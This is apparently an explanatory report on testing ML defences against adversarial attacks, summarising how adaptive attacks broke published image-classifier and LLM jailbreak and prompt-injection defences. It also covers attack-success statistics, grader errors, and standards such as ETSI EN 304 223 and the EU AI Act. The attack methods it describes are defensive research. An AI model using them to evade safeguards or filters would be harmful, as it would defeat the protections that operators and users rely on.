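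Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences that were presented at one 2018 machine learning conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under the team's new attacks, four of the seven had 0% accuracy, two had 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that three of the seven papers also proposed adding. The team tested each defence under the threat model its own paper had specified. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

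### A long record of broken defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. According to the NIST taxonomy, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences in 2020 and described how to design an attack for each new defence. The taxonomy also cites later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

This record doesn't show how often defences fail in general, because researchers may pick targets they expect to break. This is less of a problem for Athalye and colleagues' study, which included every defence at the conference that met their criteria.

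In *Security of Machine Learning*, a report on a research seminar, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues (2022) blame false claims of robustness partly on attacks that failed for technical reasons. Guidelines for better tests existed but hadn't solved the problem, and testers lacked automatic tools for finding faults in an attack.

Papers that propose attacks can also mislead. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note that each new gradient attack seems to beat earlier ones, but that developers test their attacks with different settings and different numbers of calls to the model. A defence may therefore withstand the attack reported as strongest without having been tested against the strongest one available.

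### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether defences for language models had the same weakness. They chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some text, score the result, keep the promising attempts and revise them. The team ran this loop in four ways:

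- **Gradients.** The attack estimates which replacement tokens would help. The team found this unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then updates this attacker.
- **Search.** One language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, and another comments on them and scores them.
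- **People.** More than 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team used the methods that seemed most likely to succeed. These are the results of the automated attacks:

| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
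| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The same benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate for it. The human contestants beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively in 100%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, but it does show that people may well succeed where an automated attack fails.

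Nasr and colleagues allowed a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a successful attack existed, not how much computing it would take. They also gave the search attack each filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. The tests differed from one defence to another, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. The team still considers filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

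### Follow-up tests in 2026

Later tests suggest that an adaptive attack can succeed with few queries. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an attack that uses a language model to improve each injection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached 71%, probably partly because they used more queries, though the test conditions also differed.

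Some defences provided protection in the *AutoDojo* tests, especially system-level ones, which place controls around the language model instead of relying on it to recognise an attack. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were of this kind. Progent is a system-level defence whose developers report attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% against their own adaptive attacks.

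Developers have an interest in reporting a low attack success rate, so independent tests matter. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a useful design for such a test. The testers run the same tasks in three conditions: a standard attack on an unprotected agent, the same attack on an agent with Progent, and an adaptive attack on the agent with Progent. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much protection Progent adds, and the third shows how much of it remains once the attacker adapts. The adaptive attack targets the language model that writes Progent's rules, because the rest of the defence is ordinary, predictable code.

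*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports using ordinary code as a defence. Its adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was a program that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a program can check for a secret more easily than for harmful advice, so this defence may not work as well against jailbreaks.

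### Checks that expose a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients, which a tester can turn into checks:

- **More steps must not help the defender.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network passes, because its accuracy kept falling as the attack took more steps.
- **A larger budget must help the attacker.** If doubling a small ε doesn't raise the success rate, the attack has probably stalled.
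- **An unlimited budget must reach full success.** An attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the whole picture. If some images still survive, the attack is faulty.
- **White-box attacks must beat black-box ones.** The white-box attacker has all the same options and more information. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests fails this check, because Square Attack fooled it more often than the best gradient attack did.
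- **Random guessing must not find what the gradient attack missed.** In the mail filter with rounding, about 1.3% of random changes within ε = 0.06 get the spam through. A tester who tried 100,000 of them would find about 1,300 successes, compared with none for FGSM.

Similar checks make sense for language models. The tester should first run the attack with the defence switched off, because if an attack fails on an unprotected model, its failure on a protected one is weak evidence that the defence works. An attack built for a particular defence should also do at least as well against it as older attacks. DeepMind's tests of Gemini failed this check in eight of 24 combinations.

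A failed check shows that the test needs a better attack. Passing every check is weaker evidence that the attack is good enough, because an attack can improve steadily with more steps and a larger budget and still miss the kind of change that would fool the model. The defender claims that no attack works, so a single successful one disproves the claim.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can therefore rule out success rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, zero successes in n attempts rules out rates above about 3/n.

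A 1% attack success rate can still be dangerous when the attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so 100 attempts at 1% each give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent could resist every attack in the 300-attempt test and still be more likely than not to be compromised by someone who tries 100 times. To show that the risk over 100 attempts is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,840 attempts without a success.

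By the same rule, the 15,000 attacks without a leak are consistent with a leak rate of up to 0.02%. At that rate, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why an adapting attacker breaks the arithmetic

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, but test attempts are often similar to one another. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent results. If all ten fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

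The average attack success rate also hides differences between tasks. An average of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding on every task, or that attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the others. In the second case, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task still has only a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, but one who can find the weak task succeeds every time.

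Real results lie between these extremes. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If each of 200 attempts had independently had that chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The measured success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

Adaptation, by contrast, raises the risk. An attacker can study each failure and keep the wording that came closest, so the 100th attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. After one success, he can send the same text to other people. The original tests of the 12 language-model defences used attacks from a fixed list or a weak search, so their low attack success rates apply only to those attacks. No formula can convert them into the rate for an attacker who adapts.

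The tester has to run an adaptive attack and report how its success rate grows with the number of attempts. The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues used 160 attempts per case, in 32 sessions of five rounds. Even if each attempt independently had only a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 80% of cases. A per-case success rate after 160 attempts therefore isn't comparable to a rate from a single attempt.

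### Errors by the grader

A reported success rate also depends on how the attacks are graded. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 2%. An automatic grader correctly identifies 80% of the successes but also counts 3% of the failures as successes. It would count 16 real successes and about 29 false ones, for a reported rate of 4.5%.

If a new defence cuts the real successes from 20 to two, the grader reports about 32 successes, or 3.2%, so a 90% reduction looks like a reduction of less than a third. The grader underestimates the success rate when an attack is very successful. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, it reports about 72% instead of 90%.

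If the tester knows both error rates, he can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate).

In the first example, this is (0.045 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.03), or about 2%. The correction works only if the error rates measured on sample replies also apply to the replies the attack produces. An attack that searches for a high score may instead find replies that fool the grader. Nasr and colleagues warn that graders built from machine learning models have this weakness, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

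A tester should check a random sample of the attacks recorded as failures as well as those recorded as successes, because checking only the successes removes false alarms but doesn't find successful attacks that the grader missed. Hand checks matter most on platforms such as *PIArena* (2026), which tests prompt-injection defences on many kinds of task and uses a language model as a judge. They matter less when a program can confirm whether an agent took the forbidden action.

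### What real attackers do

A test can satisfy all these requirements and still measure an attack that no real attacker would use. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then examined pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, where, as mentioned earlier, attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images.

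NIST reports the 100 adversarial examples as part of 4,600 uncertain samples, but the team's slides list about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 alone, so the share could be closer to 1% than 2%. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the model's training data, rather than deliberate attempts to evade it.

The sample misses highly effective adversarial examples because it contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A page that the detector misclassified with high confidence would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for better forensic methods.

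A larger sample partly fills the gap. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand, not only uncertain cases. Attackers had removed logos, changed their colours, or rewritten a lower-case brand name in capitals. Some pages had no login form, so detectors that looked for one missed them. The pages came from an industry service that collects phishing reports, so the sample still excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

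Some practitioners in the surveys that Biggio and colleagues describe had seen evasion or poisoning in practice, but neither seemed frequent. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases and argues that many carry limited risk. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it.

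### Worst-case tests and realistic tests

Supporters of realistic tests argue that a test should reflect what attackers can do and the resources they need to do it. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. The first layers block attacks that need many queries, and the spammer gets no immediate answer to learn from. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that most defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they use in network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query.

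Query counts are a poor measure of the effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning published at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

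Reuse can make a bypass much cheaper per attack. If a bypass takes ten hours of work at $50 an hour, it costs $500. That is a lot for one phishing page, but only 50 cents a page if a criminal copies it to 1,000 pages.

Defenders of worst-case tests can reply that past attackers used simple tricks because simple tricks worked. Once a developer blocks cropping and blurring, attackers have a reason to try something harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow the same search strategy as a gradient attack without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. A gradient attack therefore lets the tester quickly find weaknesses that a patient outsider might also find.

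The two approaches also conflict less than they seem to. Ji and colleagues found that both visible changes to logos and calculated pixel changes could seriously weaken detectors that rely on logos, so a developer who tested only one kind would have missed the detectors' weakness to the other.

Realistic tests are the better guide to how much harm a system is likely to suffer now and what to repair first. They need current data as well as current attacks. Biggio and colleagues describe work on Android malware in which detection rates fell quickly when the test apps were newer than the training apps. Mixing old and new apps at random hides this decline.

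Worst-case tests are the better basis for a claim that a defence works, because attackers can study a published defence. They seem especially important for language-model agents. Most of the evidence that attackers prefer simple methods comes from phishing and spam before 2024 and concerns attacks that needed specialist mathematics. An attack on an agent can consist of ordinary sentences that another language model can write and revise, so a strong adaptive attack is already fairly close to what a real attacker could do.

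## What security guidance and law require

A company that tests and retrains its models carefully may still have to prove it to customers or regulators. Several official documents describe what it should do, but most are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its robustness rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. None of these documents specifies a perturbation budget or an attack success rate that a model must meet.

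### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from other countries. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the guidelines are mainly for providers who use a model hosted by an organisation or reach one through an external interface. The agencies advised these providers to release a system only after a security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and to treat major updates like new versions.

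The UK government turned this kind of advice into numbered provisions in its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025 after a consultation in 2024. ETSI, the European standards body, reissued the provisions that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then adopted them as a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), after an approval procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. According to Wired-Gov, the UK planned to update its Code to match.

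National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This deadline doesn't oblige any company to follow the standard. The catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard.

A contract can still bind a company to the standard. Under provision 5.1.2-7, anyone who follows the standard must investigate an outside provider before hiring it, and should make sure that the provider follows the standard too. If a few large buyers insist on this, their suppliers may have little choice but to comply.

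### What EN 304 223 requires and what it recommends

ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A company that ignores a "should" can still claim to conform. (ETSI's drafting rules forbid the word "must" except in quotations.) The difference is easy to lose in a summary, so this table keeps the two apart for the provisions that matter most to testing and retraining:

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
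| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Design and build the system to withstand them (5.1.2-2) | |
| Audit trail | Record the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3) | Log changes to system prompts and configuration (5.2.4-3) |
| Threat modelling | Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1), including those from new or changed settings (5.1.3-1.1) | Review the threat model regularly and cover attacks specific to AI (5.1.3-1) |
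| Recovery | Plan for attacks on AI systems (5.2.1-3); create and test a recovery plan (5.2.2-5) | Ensure that a known good state can be restored (5.2.1-3.1) |
| Public training data | Document where it came from, how the developer got it and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2) | Record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time (5.2.4-2.1) |
| Data checks | Check and sanitise data, and repeat this when revising a model after user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1) | |
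| Testing before release | Test every released model in a security assessment (5.2.5-1); test again before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1) |
| Updates | Tell users before updating a model (5.2.3-4) | Treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests (5.4.1-2) |
| Monitoring | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Analyse the logs for drift, poisoning and other anomalies (5.4.2-2) |

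ETSI assigns these duties to roles. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data. One company can hold all three roles, as the malware-detection company in the earlier example probably would.

Provision 5.1.2-2, which sounds the most demanding, requires developers and operators to ensure that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This is better understood as a duty to plan for attacks and take proportionate measures, because ETSI also accepts that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk after all controls are applied (5.1.3-4) and lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk (5.1.3-1.3). If the provision were taken literally, probably no current image classifier would comply, since even the leading CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of attacked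 images. Assessors have to decide what is proportionate without a numerical threshold.

ETSI requires a threat analysis but only recommends that it cover attacks specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning and two privacy attacks. Evasion isn't listed, although the list is open-ended and provision 5.1.2-2 clearly covers evasion. A developer who copied the examples into a checklist could produce a threat model that omits adversarial examples.

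The recovery provisions are similarly uneven. A company must create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but the ability to restore a known good state is only recommended. This may be because, as ETSI acknowledges in the guide that accompanies the standard, restoring an old state won't always be possible and the developer may have to train a new model. Restoration is hardest for systems that learn continuously, because they may have no recent version that everyone trusts. But a company that retrains every three months has little excuse for not keeping its last few versions and their data.

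In its provisions on public training data, ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poison only after training, "if at all". If developers record the source and time of collection, they can check whether their training data includes pages from a website that is later reported as poisoned. They need the date to tell whether they collected the data before the poisoning. If the attacker bought an expired domain in March and the developer downloaded its images in January, the images are probably safe.

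### When a retrained model needs new tests

ETSI's provision 5.2.5-1 requires a security assessment for all models released to operators or users, while 5.4.1-2 only recommends new tests, and only for major updates. The two provisions make more sense together if the compulsory test applies to the first release and later tests are partly up to the developer. A retrained model is arguably another released model, but if 5.2.5-1 made testing compulsory for every update, 5.4.1-2 would be unnecessary.

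ETSI doesn't define "major". For the malware company, a new architecture would surely count, and a routine quarterly update with a few thousand new apps might not. Yet an update that doesn't look major can still remove protection, as it did in the earlier example of a detector that gained 50 detections and lost 30.

The standard requires a developer who revises a model in response to user feedback to check and sanitise the data again, whatever the size of the revision, but only recommends testing the revised model with attacks. Since filters often miss poisoned data that resembles clean data, testing the finished model deserves at least as much weight. A sensible policy would be to run automated attacks on every release and reserve new manual red teaming for changes in architecture, data source or purpose.

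Under 5.2.3-3, companies that build on other people's models also have to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so they can't rely on the supplier's published results alone.

### Worked examples and test methods

A companion guide, TR 104 128 (ETSI, 2025), explains each provision, with examples for four imaginary systems: a chatbot application, a fraud detector, a commercial language-model platform and an open-access language model from a small organisation. It covers the April 2025 specification, whose wording is nearly the same as the standard's.

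The fraud detector is closest to the systems in the earlier sections. To follow the guide, its developer would:

1. Model the threats to both the running system and the development environment, including evasion, poisoning and model tampering.
2. Keep versions of every model and dataset, and log changes to both.
3. Test against the evasion attacks in the threat model before release.
4. Tell operators about weaknesses, for example that the detector catches fewer evasion attacks when the customer has used the same vendor before.
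5. Run adversarial robustness tests after major retraining with new datasets.
6. Keep a backup of the latest clean dataset and model, and a manual process to keep the business running while the team restores a tested version.

The chatbot's operator uses somebody else's language model, so the equivalent of retraining is switching to a new major version of that model. ETSI suggests automated tests to check that the guardrails still work after the switch. In the section on drift, the operator takes no action because the system doesn't train on user prompts.

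The guide is good at showing what evidence a company might keep, but much less specific about how much is enough. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. One example limits each user of the platform to "X requests per minute" without giving a value for X. ETSI also leaves how to verify conformity outside the guide's scope.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes technical methods, including the attacks covered earlier and ways to decide when to stop testing and whether a model has passed. To decide when to stop, the tester has to combine the report's several measures of robustness with a goal set before the test.

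One of these measures is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. For a simple layer, it is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights leading into one neuron. The weights in the earlier mail filter are 2, −1 and 3, so the constant is 6. No attack within an L∞ budget of ε can therefore move the score by more than 6ε. The developer could then set a goal such as "no message scoring above 0.6 may get through when ε is 0.1". ETSI notes that calculating the constant for a large network may be infeasible. With a loose estimate, robust models would fail.

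Pass or fail decisions are difficult because nobody knows the right answer to every test input in advance. One solution is differential testing, in which testers compare the system's outputs with those of another system that does the same job and investigate every difference. After retraining, the previous version is a convenient reference. It can also be wrong, and if both versions share a backdoor, they will give the same wrong answer.

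TR 104 066 covers only the machine learning component. For an agent with filters, tools and access to a mailbox, most of the risk comes from how the parts interact, so the developer needs other methods for the complete system.

### How an assessor would check conformity

ETSI has planned a conformance assessment specification, TS 104 216, for checking whether a company follows EN 304 223. That standard already cites the specification by number, so readers could assume it exists, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. Its current status is worth checking in ETSI's public catalogue before anyone promises a customer an assessment based on it.

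ETSI's work on connected household devices is one example of how testing against a security standard may work. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes a baseline standard and a separate specification, TS 103 701, for testing devices against it. The baseline lets manufacturers choose their own security measures, and the specification gives assessors a common method so that their results are comparable.

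Under that method, the manufacturer first states which provisions the device meets and supplies the technical details. The assessor checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision, then tests the device to see whether it matches the description.

Applied to the malware company, an assessor could handle the main provisions like this:

- **Data checks (5.2.1-4.1).** Ask how the company checks new apps, then submit a harmless marked file that breaks its rules and see whether the system catches it.
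- **Public training data (5.2.4-2).** Pick 50 training samples at random and ask for the origin of each.
- **Testing before release (5.2.5-1).** Compare the date of the security assessment with the release date, and check that the tested model has the same cryptographic hash as the released one.
- **Recovery (5.2.2-5 and 5.2.1-3.1).** Ask the company to restore an earlier version on a spare machine, including its data and settings.

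These checks are all practical, but none measures how robust the classifier is. An assessor could confirm that the company ran a test without knowing whether the attack was strong. Judging that would take an attacker's skills, which is presumably why ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant technical knowledge.

The standard for household devices requires manufacturers to record why they didn't follow a recommendation. EN 304 223 has no such rule, so a developer can skip the recommended tests after a major update without giving a reason. Adding the rule would take little effort and improve the standard.

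Frequent retraining causes a different problem, because an assessment in January may describe a model that the company replaced in April. ETSI (2026) acknowledges that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment. This should help with anything a program can measure, such as missing records or a fall in accuracy. It seems less suited to finding new kinds of attack, and an attacker who learns which measurements are monitored can try to leave them unchanged.

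### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and some biometric uses, and to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs.

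The Act doesn't define an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, so in effect each provider chooses one. Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions the level they tested for. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which might eventually make these statements comparable.

Many systems discussed in earlier sections fall outside Article 15. A spam filter isn't normally high-risk. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring category, so Article 15 probably wouldn't cover ETSI's hypothetical fraud detector either. For such systems, a voluntary standard may be the most specific guidance available.

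The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to the uses the Act lists and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting them for the AI Act, including on robustness and cybersecurity. A non-binding conformity guide from the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA, written before the amendment passed, describes the harmonised standards as still awaiting approval. EN 304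 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it brings no such presumption. Providers can check the Official Journal to see whether a standard does.

For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, providers assess their own systems. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an independent body, and regulated products follow the procedures in the safety laws that already cover them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this reliance on older laws because the resulting classification doesn't adequately consider risks specific to AI. A mechanically simple and safe product can still contain a classifier that is easy to fool.

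Retraining can trigger a new assessment. Under Article 43, a provider has to repeat the procedure after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications. A provider who describes quarterly retraining in the original documents can therefore retrain without a new assessment each time. Planned retraining still needs its own tests, because the provider can't foresee what an attacker will put in the data. The provider's continuing duties under Article 15 are another good reason to run them.

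Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level reached by the largest language models. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, using protocols that reflect the state of the art. They must also protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Until harmonised standards exist, providers can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply.

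The adversarial testing in Article 55 mainly concerns large-scale harm, such as help with weapons. A prompt injection that makes an agent forward one user's passport number may be a serious security failure without being a systemic risk. Article 55 also sets no schedule for repeating the tests.

### NIST, MITRE, OWASP and ISO

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, gives regulators and testers a common vocabulary. It describes adversarial training, randomized smoothing and data sanitisation along with their weaknesses, but doesn't prescribe a test procedure or retraining schedule.

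Two newer NIST projects are closer to instructions. The Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, relates AI risks to the outcomes in NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework. The control overlays, which NIST proposed in August 2025, adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including fine-tuning predictive models and running agents. US federal agencies already have to apply controls from that catalogue, so the overlays could have more authority with them than NIST's other AI documents do.

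MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and countermeasures. The countermeasures include sanitising training data, limiting queries, hardening models and checking them for backdoor triggers. A tester can use ATLAS to find attacks missing from a threat model. ATLAS doesn't specify how strong each attack should be.

OWASP, a non-profit for software security, publishes a *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. It recommends regular simulated attacks to help protect against prompt injection, and tracking the origin and versions of data to help protect against poisoning. ETSI suggests that the imaginary chatbot's testers use this list and pay particular attention to instructions hidden in uploaded PDF files. The list is a good start for a small team, but an adaptive attacker can still succeed against a product that has passed a test for each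 risk.

ISO/IEC 24029 is the most mathematical of the group. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its second covers formal methods, such as proving that a prediction stays the same throughout a range of inputs chosen by the user. The standard suits networks small enough to verify and doesn't address poisoned training data.

### The documents side by side

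| Document | Legal force | Adversarial testing | Retesting after retraining | Training-data controls | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Voluntary | Security evaluation before release | Treat major updates like new versions | Track and protect data | Nobody |
| UK Code of Practice | Voluntary | Security testing before release | Recommended for major updates | Data checks and records of sources | Nobody |
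| EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Security testing before release | Recommended for major updates | Data checks required, also after revisions based on feedback | Customers or hired assessors |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Usually the provider, sometimes an independent body; national authorities enforce |
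| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 on models with systemic risk | Required and documented | No set schedule | No specific rule on poisoning | European Commission |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Describes attacks and defences | No procedure | Describes defences | Nobody |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile and overlays | Voluntary; the underlying controls bind federal agencies | Part of wider risk assessment | Part of change control | Part of wider data protection | The organisation or its auditors |
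| MITRE ATLAS | Voluntary | Lists techniques to test | No procedure | Sanitise data | Nobody |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Voluntary | Regular simulated attacks | No set trigger | Track origin and versions | The organisation or its testers |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Statistical, formal and empirical methods | No set trigger | Outside its subject | The user or a hired assessor |

### Whether to set attack budgets and pass marks

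The main argument for numerical requirements is that without them a weak test can meet the same wording as a strong one. For example, two suppliers could each report that they tested their classifier against adversarial attacks, when one used a single FGSM step with a tiny ε and the other spent a month on adaptive attacks. Both can say that they tested the model in a security assessment, although the second spent far more money. A minimum budget and a named set of attacks would let buyers compare the two suppliers. It would also give companies some certainty about what a regulator will accept as "appropriate".

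But whether a model passes depends on how it is tested. If the pass mark were 50% robust accuracy, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would pass under FGSM but fail under 20 steps of PGD. The same is true of language models. If a law had capped the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks at 25% over 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been allowed according to Anthropic's figures but banned according to OpenAI's.

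The standard would also have to specify the sample size. Given the margins of error calculated earlier, a measured robust accuracy of 54% would clearly exceed a 50% threshold with 1,000 images but not with 100.

Even a well-designed pass mark can make a system worse. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the robustness setting from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 2.4 points, just enough to clear a hypothetical 50% pass mark, and reduced clean accuracy by 3.5 points. If every error does the same harm, the change reduces total errors only when attackers alter more than about 59% of all inputs, and few systems are attacked that often. The change might still be right where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, but the writers of a general standard can't know whether that is true of a given system.

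Perturbation budgets also differ by type of input. A limit of 8/255 per pixel cannot be applied to a program file, and it does not cover a phishing page with a cropped logo. Attacks improve faster than standards. Formal approval of EN 304 223 took three months and followed nearly two years of earlier documents, while an adaptive attacker may need only hours to get past a particular defence. Developers would also tune their models to any fixed test, which would make a good result less informative over time.

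A single pass mark for all AI systems would probably do more harm than good, but the current documents leave too much unspecified. A general standard could at least require every test report to state the threat model, budget, attacks, number of attempts, sample size, and results on clean and attacked inputs. It could also require at least one adaptive attack by somebody who didn't build the defence. These rules would apply to a spam filter as well as to an agent, and they wouldn't go out of date with each new attack.

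Numerical requirements make more sense in narrow fields where the inputs have a physical meaning and people can agree on the harm. The collision-avoidance networks mentioned earlier have five inputs, so a regulator could specify the exact range of flight conditions in which the advice has to be right. A buyer of a malware detector could require in the contract, for example, that each new version detect at least 90% of 1,000 modified malicious apps that still run, and miss no more than 1% of those the previous version caught. The buyer can raise the required detection rate or replace the samples at each renewal, which is much easier than amending a European standard.
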